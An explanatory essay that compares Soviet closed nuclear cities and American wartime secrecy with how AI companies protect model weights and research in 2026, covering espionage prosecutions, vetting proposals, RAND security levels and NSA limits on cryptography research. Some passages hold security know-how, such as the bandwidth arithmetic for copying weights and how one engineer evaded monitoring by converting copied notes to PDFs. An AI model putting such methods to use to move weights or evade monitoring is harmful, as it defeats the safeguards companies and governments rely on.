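Children had to keep the secret too. Nadezhda Kutepova was born in Ozersk, but her birth certificate gave Chelyabinsk as her birthplace. When she visited her grandmother in the 1970s and 1980s, her parents told her never to say where she was from and to get away from anyone who asked, according to Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*. A younger woman from Ozersk told OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, that she was 16 before she realized that people could enter other cities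 without passing a checkpoint.

### What residents got in return

Residents had better housing, food and health care than most Soviet citizens, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017). Sarov had new schools, a hospital and a cinema, and its leading scientists lived in spacious villas. Stalin told Kurchatov that even a country as poor as theirs could afford to keep a small number of people in comfort, and he mentioned country houses and cars.

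That remark comes from the Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, a summary of a talk by the historian Kate Brown, who coined the word for such towns. In her view, plant managers learned early that the best way to keep workers loyal was to make them comfortable. Residents could see how people lived in neighboring towns and knew how much they could lose.

This probably overstates the role of comfort in the late 1940s, when Ozersk was a building site full of prisoners and hardly anyone could leave. Bukharin attributes the secrecy of those years largely to fear of punishment, strengthened by real patriotism. But comfort helps explain why the system lasted. Residents could leave for the day after 1957, and they generally came back.

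Only permanent residents got these benefits. Tens of thousands of temporary workers came to Ozersk to clean up spills and build new facilities, and they often received the highest radiation doses. Nobody measured those doses, and the workers took their health problems with them when they left.

### The river and the explosion

Compartmentalization made the plutonium plant more dangerous. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran a purification shop there, recalled putting plutonium paste in a box and sending it on without knowing how much plutonium the box held. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction, as Feynman had warned about uranium at Oak Ridge. Even when Gladyshev became chief engineer, only the director knew the production plans.

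People outside the fence suffered the greatest harm. From its first months of operation, the plant discharged radioactive waste into the Techa River. In 1950 its operators introduced a process meant to remove much of the radioactivity from the most dangerous waste, but in July 1951 they discovered that it didn't work.

About 28,000 people downstream used the river's water for farming, washing and drinking. Many developed fatigue, aches and anemia, which Soviet doctors eventually diagnosed as chronic radiation syndrome. When people suspected the plant, officials blamed heavy drinking, inbreeding or fear of radiation, according to the Wilson Center. These explanations sounded more plausible because the young, well-fed residents of Ozersk were healthier than the national average.

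On September 29, 1957, a waste tank at the plant exploded. It released about 20 million curies, roughly the radioactivity of 20 tons of radium, and contaminated between 5,800 and 8,900 square miles, according to Bukharin and colleagues. The authorities moved about 10,000 villagers away but announced nothing. People later called the explosion the Kyshtym accident, after a nearby town, because Ozersk did not officially exist.

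Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, described the accident in a magazine article in 1976, and some Western nuclear experts refused to believe him. He then found evidence in Soviet scientific journals, where ecologists had published studies of plants and animals in contaminated lakes and fields without explaining how the radioactivity got there. Like Morland, Medvedev had pieced a secret together from published material. The CIA had received reports of an accident long before 1976 but had also kept them secret. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

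Some of this secrecy had a military purpose, since the composition of the waste might have helped foreign analysts estimate how much plutonium the plant made. But the villagers only needed to know which water and fields to avoid, and hiding that mainly protected officials from blame.

### What Western intelligence learned

By 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet site that made plutonium or enriched uranium, as well as the laboratory at Sarov. Reactors and enrichment plants were too big to hide from spy planes and satellites. American scientists also learned a good deal about the design of Soviet weapons from the radioactive debris of atmospheric tests, until both countries moved their tests underground after 1963.

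American analysts had much more trouble finding out what happened inside the buildings. A pilot centrifuge plant opened at Novouralsk, another closed city, in 1957, and a full industrial plant was running by 1964. That same year, the analysts judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union was producing significant amounts of uranium-235 with centrifuges.

Gernot Zippe, the Austrian centrifuge designer, had learned the technology while working in the Soviet program. Soviet officials considered his Western patents plagiarism of their own invention but did not protest, because that would have revealed that they were using centrifuges. Bukharin quotes a participant who complained that the silence had done enormous economic damage, since the Soviet Union could not patent the design abroad.

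Zippe was one of many German and Austrian specialists who worked in the Soviet program after the war. The government couldn't keep most of them permanently, so it excluded the Germans from direct weapons work and made foreign specialists wait two years before going home. The Germans still gave the West much of its early information about Soviet facilities, people and technical plans. This is fairly good evidence that restricting movement worked, because the people who could eventually leave were the ones who talked. But they also had less reason to be loyal, so the freedom to leave may not fully explain why they talked.

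By the mid-1960s, leaving Ozersk off the map hid it from Soviet citizens much more effectively than from the CIA. Even so, the government did not officially acknowledge the closed nuclear cities until 1992. The centrifuges stayed secret because foreign agents could not get inside the plant or recruit its workers, and preventing this did not require hiding the town.

### After 1991

A Russian law of July 1992 gave the towns the formal status of "closed administrative-territorial unit". The law covered 47 settlements, ten under the nuclear ministry and the rest under the Defense Ministry. By 2024 the official list had 38, according to Raisikh. Siddiqi describes such changes as mostly administrative, and all ten nuclear cities are still closed. They are now part of the territory of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation.

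Bukharin and colleagues estimate that the ten cities had about 750,000 residents in 1999, about 130,000 of whom worked at nuclear facilities. NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* gives a figure of 600,000 residents and workers. The higher figure is more convincing for the 1990s, because six of the cities, including Sarov and Ozersk, had about 478,000 people between them. Sarov now has a little under 100,000.

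Visitors still need a pass. In 2011 the easiest ways to get one were to have close relatives in the city, find a job there or marry a resident, according to a Russian magazine article translated by Aftergood (2011). In 1999 foreigners typically had to wait at least 45 days for permission, and two of the cities had never admitted any.

The closed cities depended heavily on the state. When the Soviet Union ended, wages went unpaid, and residents who had enjoyed well-stocked shops faced severe shortages. A program begun in 1988 to move the plants into civilian production failed, partly because the plants had high costs and little investment or commercial experience. Secrecy also put off customers and investors. The United States, worried that unpaid scientists might sell their skills to other governments, started a program in 1998 to help create civilian jobs.

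Closed status then brought the cities money by letting them keep the taxes they collected instead of sending them to Moscow. Kudrik (1998) reported that the underfunded nuclear centers were happy to accept closed status. Eight of the ten cities now have special economic zones that offer businesses tax breaks. Chereshneva (2025) points out in *On Criteria for Differentiating the Legal Regime of Closed Administrative-Territorial Units* that Rosatom controls the company managing these zones, so the main employer also has influence over what other jobs are available.

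Ozersk's residents voted to keep their fence and guards. Many people in the closed cities thought the fences protected them from crime, and by then closed status also protected the cities' budgets.

### Why the American gates could open

The US government opened the gates of Oak Ridge's residential area in March 1949 and those of Los Alamos in February 1957, the year Soviet residents got their day passes. It could open them because the towns' locations had been public since August 1945, and the remaining secrets were in buildings with their own fences and guards. Oak Ridge's plants had always stood apart from the houses, and much of the Los Alamos laboratory, which was in the middle of town during the war, had moved to a separate mesa by 1957.

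American clearance rules and criminal penalties also applied to people wherever they went, whether or not guards controlled entry to their town. And the closed gates at Los Alamos had not stopped the four known spies there.

The Soviet Union had fences around its laboratories too, so it could probably have opened the towns in the 1960s without losing many technical secrets. But it would then have had to explain the prison labor, the river and the residents' privileges. It was under little pressure to explain them, because a national censorship agency, Glavlit, controlled what newspapers could print. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes Glavlit as the center of a much larger secrecy bureaucracy. The American government had relied on newspapers' voluntary cooperation even during the Second World War, so it could hardly have hidden a town of tens of thousands of people in peacetime.

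Closed cities could be large, with hundreds of thousands of residents in all, including teachers, shopkeepers and children who had no reason to know a weapons secret. But they depended on a state that could exile prisoners, forbid travel and remove a town from every map, which no private employer could have done. In his history *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway credits the Soviet command system with an ability to mobilize resources on a massive scale. Kirkus Reviews, summarizing the book, adds that the human toll included hundreds of thousands of prisoners in uranium mines and elsewhere.

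After the mid-1950s, good living conditions partly replaced coercion, and a private employer can also offer good pay and housing. Richland, the town at Hanford, had no prison labor, yet Brown found residents who were content to give up self-government and home ownership in exchange for security. But the Soviet version also depended on state power. The government controlled supplies to the neighboring towns too, and people valued Ozersk's well-stocked shops more because the shops outside had so little.

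## How AI companies keep secrets in 2026

AI companies protect their secrets mainly with restricted files, locked rooms, monitoring and contracts, and they go to the FBI when a theft looks criminal. They can't fence in a town, open their employees' mail or send anyone to prison. Their American employees live where they like and can usually quit and start work for a competitor within days.

### What can leave, and how

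Companies that build advanced AI mainly want to protect their model weights, their training methods and what they know about unreleased models.

Someone can take a model's weights by copying a file, but the file is very large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it would take about 44 hours over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second, and about six months at 1 megabit per second. By contrast, 2,000 pages of documents at 100 kilobytes a page would take 16 seconds over the faster connection and under half an hour over the slower one.

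Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this difference when it tightened its security in May 2025. It said it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights and requiring two people to authorize access to the weights. Its published policy at the time did not require these measures to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable governments.

A limit on data transfer speed does little to protect a training method, which may be a page of code, a setting that took months to find, or the knowledge that a promising approach doesn't work. A researcher can take any of these to a new job without copying a file. Researchers also like to publish, as Fermi did, and publishing a method makes it available to everyone.

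Someone can give away an unreleased model's abilities in a sentence, but this secret doesn't last long because the company usually reveals it by selling the model. Customers can then learn from the model through distillation, which means collecting a large number of its answers and training another model to imitate them. This doesn't require a spy inside the company, just as American scientists didn't need a spy to learn from the debris of Soviet bomb tests. The White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

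### Who knows the secrets, and where they go next

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people. Many of them, such as salespeople and lawyers, don't know the important secrets, as was true of many workers on the Manhattan Project. But a far larger share of the staff does research or writes code than at Oak Ridge, and that work can't be reduced to keeping a needle in range, as the machine operators' work there was.

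Many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures are only a rough guide to the nationality of company researchers, since they include universities and some people who studied abroad have become American citizens. Still, a company that hired only citizens would lose a lot of talent. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) favors vetting people according to the risk they pose, so that companies can keep recruiting abroad.

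Researchers also move between competitors. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires stayed at least two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. Engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

OpenAI's figure works out to losing about 1.7 percent of its staff a month, much less than the 6.6 percent of plant workers that Oak Ridge lost. But unlike a calutron operator, an AI researcher who quits may know what a competitor most wants to learn.

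California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Britain is more willing to enforce them, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff there to stay out of competing jobs for up to a year. This is the closest private equivalent to the wartime rule that could keep a worker from taking another job for 60 days. DeepMind's restriction can last longer, but the company has to pay for it, and it works only because AI methods go out of date quickly.

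### Restricted rooms and shared code

OpenAI calls its form of compartmentalization "tenting". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that employees developing one model had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared part of the office. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had physical "tented spaces" and turnstiles by November 2026. OpenAI's public and private meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

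These companies have also hired people with experience of catching spies. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director, is on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

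Anthropic told the Financial Times that it strictly vets its staff and monitors them for insider threats. In a filing before it listed its shares in November, the company warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that governments or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. Former intelligence officers know how foreign agencies recruit people, but they no longer have the legal powers they had in government.

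OpenAI's written controls were also stricter than its practice. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, five people familiar with the company describe warnings that began before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

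One complaint was about OpenAI's monorepo, a single shared collection that held most of its software. Anyone with access to the code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. For years its size and complexity offered some protection, because a thief might not know where to look. AI agents can now search that much material quickly, so that protection is largely gone.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict access controls, and doesn't store the model weights in the monorepo. Both accounts can be true, since the weights may be well protected while a curious engineer can still read about many of the methods used to produce them.

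OpenAI's recent actions suggest that the critics were at least partly right, though most were anonymous and former employees may have their own grievances. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of the people. That is a large commitment of staff for a company in a race. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

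Confidentiality agreements can protect secrets that physical security can't, but they can also silence critics. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Some employees' shares were worth far more than the $12,500 fine for an insider who carelessly discloses Restricted Data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and the company released former employees from the promise.

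### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

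On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI then fired him. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January, according to *OpenAI Bugging Suspect Granted $1 Million Bail* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix.

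The complaint alleges that Alfozan was not allowed to enter the room, but that cameras recorded him near it several times. On October 5, after staff had found the recorder, he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that security staff found his bag in another room that day, with a second, similar recorder inside. Someone using a chatbot account that investigators linked to his household had asked about building a continuous audio recorder.

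Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A tool that can search all of a company's documents makes staff more productive, but it also means a spy no longer has to ask colleagues or go through filing cabinets. A company with such a tool can apply the need-to-know rule only if it sets the permissions on every document correctly.

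His purpose is still in dispute. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and was days from leaving for Saudi Arabia. The defense says the family had bought its tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging and planned to spend his paternity leave there, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview coming up.

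In November prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). But his lawyer's motion for release said the government had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the investigation wasn't over (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bugging Case*, 2026). On November 24 a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. He was to put up half himself, and three old friends guaranteed the rest (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

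Some researchers see the case as a reason for AI companies to limit employees' access more tightly (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*). Tighter limits would help with the document searches, but the conference room was already off limits to Alfozan. OpenAI needed a door there that enforced the rule, as guards did at Los Alamos by checking badges at the inner fence. OpenAI did find the recorder about two days after someone installed it, much faster than anyone caught the wartime spies.

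### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models and uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

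According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. This got around monitoring that looked for the original files. The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that Ding seemed to be at work while he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of that proof but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer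 Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex reported in October that Ding is appealing the conviction, in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

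That month the State Department also sanctioned Ding's company and the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, along with two of the firm's funds and a partnership that one of those funds owns. It accused them of taking part in or supporting the theft. Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the government could impose them without the proof it lacked in court.

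The maximum penalties for taking AI secrets overlap with the nuclear ones, but only the nuclear law goes up to life in prison.

| Offense | What prosecutors must prove about the offender's purpose | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly recording conversations | Intent to record them | 5 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner, knowing it would hurt the owner | 10 years |
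| Economic espionage | Intent or knowledge that it would benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| Passing on Restricted Data | Reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| Passing on Restricted Data | Intent to do either | Life |

The difference in what prosecutors must prove probably matters more than the difference in prison sentences. Ding promised in his application to a government talent program in Shanghai to help China build computing power at an international level. That promise wasn't enough to show that he meant to help the Chinese government. If Google's files had been Restricted Data, and he had passed them on or tried to, the same promise would have been strong evidence that he had reason to believe the files would help a foreign nation.

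Unlike Restricted Data, a trade secret must also be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers argued that his documents didn't qualify and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury disagreed. But while a bomb design remains Restricted Data however carelessly someone handles it, a company that lets thousands of employees read a document strengthens a future defendant's argument that it isn't a trade secret.

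Actual sentences vary a lot. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, got 46 months for stealing technology the US government uses to detect missile launches, according to the US Department of Justice. That is almost four times Ding's sentence for one count of the same offense, but much less than the 19 and 22 years the Toebbes got for trying to sell submarine secrets. Ding's short sentence probably won't deter an engineer who hopes to found a company worth millions, but losing any chance of American investment might deter the people who would fund it.

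### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, the day agents arrested Alfozan, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

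The dispute partly concerns METR, an independent organization that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

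Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the messages that would settle it are confidential. An outside evaluator needs employees to tell it things the public doesn't know, but a company can't let each employee decide how much to tell. A researcher might therefore, in good faith, tell METR something it needed to know for safety but that company policy forbade sharing. Both accounts could then be largely accurate, and the main question would be whether the policy was reasonable.

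The case resembles Oppenheimer's, in which officials used a real security lapse against someone whose policy advice they disliked, though it isn't clear that OpenAI had such a motive. Nuclear contractors' employees can usually confront their accusers before they lose a clearance, but most private employees in California have no right to a hearing before they lose their jobs. These three can at least look for work at a competitor.

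California protects some people who report dangers from AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and forbids the developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the Act. A catastrophe means an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Act also bars contracts that would prevent such reports, and the largest developers must set up an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

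These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. That probably includes many safety researchers, but not an engineer who comes across a problem by chance. To be protected, an employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. METR is none of these, so the Act wouldn't clearly protect a researcher who told METR too much, even about a serious danger.

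A 2016 US federal law lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It protects the person from a trade secret lawsuit over the disclosure, but not from being fired. It also doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, which may be common with a technology this new. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

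The Manhattan Project had no comparable protection, and scientists who were worried about the bomb in 1945 had to send their concerns up through the Army. Legal channels for reporting danger could help a company keep its secrets, because an employee who can go to the attorney general has less reason to go to a newspaper. This works only if employees trust the official channel, and firing three safety researchers is likely to reduce that trust, regardless of what the researchers did.

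### Travel limits in China

Chinese AI companies are mostly private too, but the state has more control over where their employees go. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States unless the trip was urgent. Those who went had to report their plans in advance and tell officials afterward what they did and whom they met. Officials feared that travelers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them to gain leverage over China.

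Two weeks later The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could not travel abroad freely because its parent company was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the Journal described strong official advice, not a published ban. The reports are still believable, because China has long kept the passports of many officials and managers of state-owned companies. Applying similar limits to people the state doesn't employ is new.

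A founder has reason to follow officials' advice not to travel, because the company needs the government's goodwill for licenses, computing power and contracts. An employer that holds its employees' passports enforces the limit itself, and the government may never have to give a written order. Soviet officials had to approve each trip out of a closed city, but a private Chinese company can do much of the work of restricting travel for the state.

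An American company that took its engineers' passports would face lawsuits and probably lose most of its researchers. Chinese researchers can change employers too, but they would still be under the same government at another Chinese company. Travel limits also make it harder for Chinese companies to hire people who want to attend foreign conferences or might someday want to work abroad. The limits mainly keep researchers, and the methods they remember, in the country. They do little to stop secrets from leaving over the internet, and DeepSeek gives away the weights of its main models anyway.

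## Proposals to bring clearances and classification to AI research

In June 2026 the US president ordered the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, partly by "assisting with personnel vetting". The order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, offered these companies some of the help with secrecy that the government had once given nuclear contractors. Other proposals would use more state power, and the most far-reaching would classify AI research by law or create a single government project.

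### Help with background checks

AI companies can't search intelligence files, so government help would add a check they can't do themselves. Khawam and Schnabel want companies to use this help to keep employing foreign researchers, whose position became uncertain a week after the order.

On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to let any foreign person use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on June 30, but it could impose similar ones on a future model.

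Its authority came from export law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defense contractors and chip makers have complied with this rule for decades by writing technology control plans, which set out who may see what.

Khawam and Schnabel would adapt these plans to AI. For most employees, a company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help make weapons, would also answer questions about their travel, business ties and official contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would go through something close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

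The background checks would be cheap. Vetting 1,000 people would cost about $5.6 million at the 2019 price of a Q clearance investigation. The delay would be a bigger problem than the expense, though the main clearance agency says AI is cutting some checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

Chinese researchers would be the hardest cases. A company that needs an export license for an employee has to apply for that person individually and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. The government's policy is to refuse licenses to share military technical data with Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel expect companies to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons tests, but not from advanced models in general.

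California law is another obstacle. Employers there that hire an outside investigator must tell applicants what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies can't properly check for foreign influence under these rules, because they shouldn't show the result to a possible spy. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's rules for a few sensitive jobs.

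This would make spies easier to catch, but it could put an AI researcher in the same position as William Greene, the engineer who lost his clearance because of statements from accusers he couldn't question. The company couldn't explain its decision either, because it wouldn't know the reason. If the government gives such recommendations, an independent office should review them first, as one already does for contractor employees.

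*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends vetting designed for access to sensitive AI. The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 people from industry, government and research. Vetting isn't among the ten priorities that participants rated most important, which include a national policy to deter foreign governments from stealing AI and tamper-resistant hardware to hold model weights.

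The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services. These authors may benefit if others adopt its technical recommendations. The ranking is still sensible, because hardware that blocks the release of the weights also works against a spy investigators have cleared.

### The foreign researchers who already know

Barring foreigners would be simpler than vetting them, but it would exclude much of the field. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" and favors open research with safeguards in a few clearly defined areas.

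People who are turned away also keep their ideas. The Federation of American Scientists notes that researchers who lose federal grants because of their affiliations can look for money elsewhere, and now know that the government rejected them over security and not because the idea was bad. It concludes that exclusion can make an adversary more likely to get both the person and the technology. Vannevar Bush made a similar argument in 1942 for clearing Arthur Compton.

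This argument is strong against removing people who already know a company's methods, but weaker against rejecting new applicants, who have less to take with them. A company could reasonably be stricter with applicants than with current staff, although nuclear clearance rules never made that distinction.

The US government's position on global talent has shifted. The 2025 National Security Strategy said that global talent "undercuts American workers". But a White House strategy of August 2026 promised to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields important to national security, according to Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*.

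### Security levels

Vetting staff does not stop someone from stealing a model by breaking into a computer from abroad. In 2024 the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and proposed five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth should stop the most important operations of the most capable governments.

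The report advised companies to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access to them. It concluded that stopping the most capable attackers would need much more investment. The Security Level 5 Task Force has since drafted a standard for the fifth level. Like Khawam and Schnabel's plan, it matches vetting, monitoring and access controls to what each person can reach.

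These levels are recommendations. The government could write them into its contracts, but other companies could ignore them unless Congress passed a law. Several writers want the government to do more. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, recommended raising security requirements for AI companies and data centers while also attracting foreign talent. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* supports government help. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the companies' security shouldn't be a private business decision.

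*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that government agencies publish hazard levels for AI models within six months. The levels would be modeled partly on the categories the Department of Energy uses for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check that they had the safeguards each level required.

The comparison with nuclear facilities is useful but imperfect, because a model's abilities are harder to measure than plutonium, which an inspector can weigh. Those abilities show up only in tests, and they can grow when someone gives the model better tools, so a company might not know that it had the wrong safeguards until after a theft.

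Gekker and colleagues want public investment in protections that no single company could justify commercially, which would make cost less of an obstacle. The AEC reimbursed its contractors for security, but it also owned the plants and could decide what to protect. AI companies would be using public money to protect their own property, so the government would have good reason to ask for some control in return.

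### Clearances for code-breaking research

According to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) is considering requiring government clearances for AI company staff who do sensitive work on cryptography, the mathematics of codes. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, would also get the first look at any important discovery, and customers would find it harder to use commercial models to look for weaknesses in encryption.

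*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had told the NSA their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on this mathematics. They hadn't broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. At the NSA's request, Anthropic paused its research in October, Google paused in November, and OpenAI also stopped.

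This closely resembles what happened in the 1960s, when the AEC asked four companies to stop private centrifuge research and all four complied. The NSA's legal position is weaker than the AEC's was, because no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act covers cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for private employees on secret government projects, but has rarely used them to control theoretical science. In the 1990s it tried to restrict the use and export of advanced encryption and eventually failed.

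Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government should decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking. But Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts think the controls would hurt national security. According to Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, foreign employees could lose access even to research they had written themselves.

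*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limiting the search for weaknesses in encryption would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The nuclear comparison fails here because people go on using flawed encryption until someone tells them about the flaw, whereas keeping a bomb design secret leaves nobody less safe from that bomb. Publishing the full attack immediately would also be dangerous, because replacing encryption takes time. Secrecy is therefore easiest to justify as a short delay while engineers make repairs, which doesn't require classifying the whole field.

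In early December the NSA and a group of technology companies announced that some widely used encryption was weaker than people had thought, and urged organizations to replace it. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, lost more than 20 percent of its value. The NSA and the companies withheld the method, but every rival could learn from the announcement that one existed, just as the world learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked.

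### Classifying AI research by law

Congress could go further and create an AI version of Restricted Data. Some government agencies could then classify certain kinds of AI research, even if it was privately funded, and publishing it would carry penalties like those for disclosing other secrets. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how such a law would fare in court.

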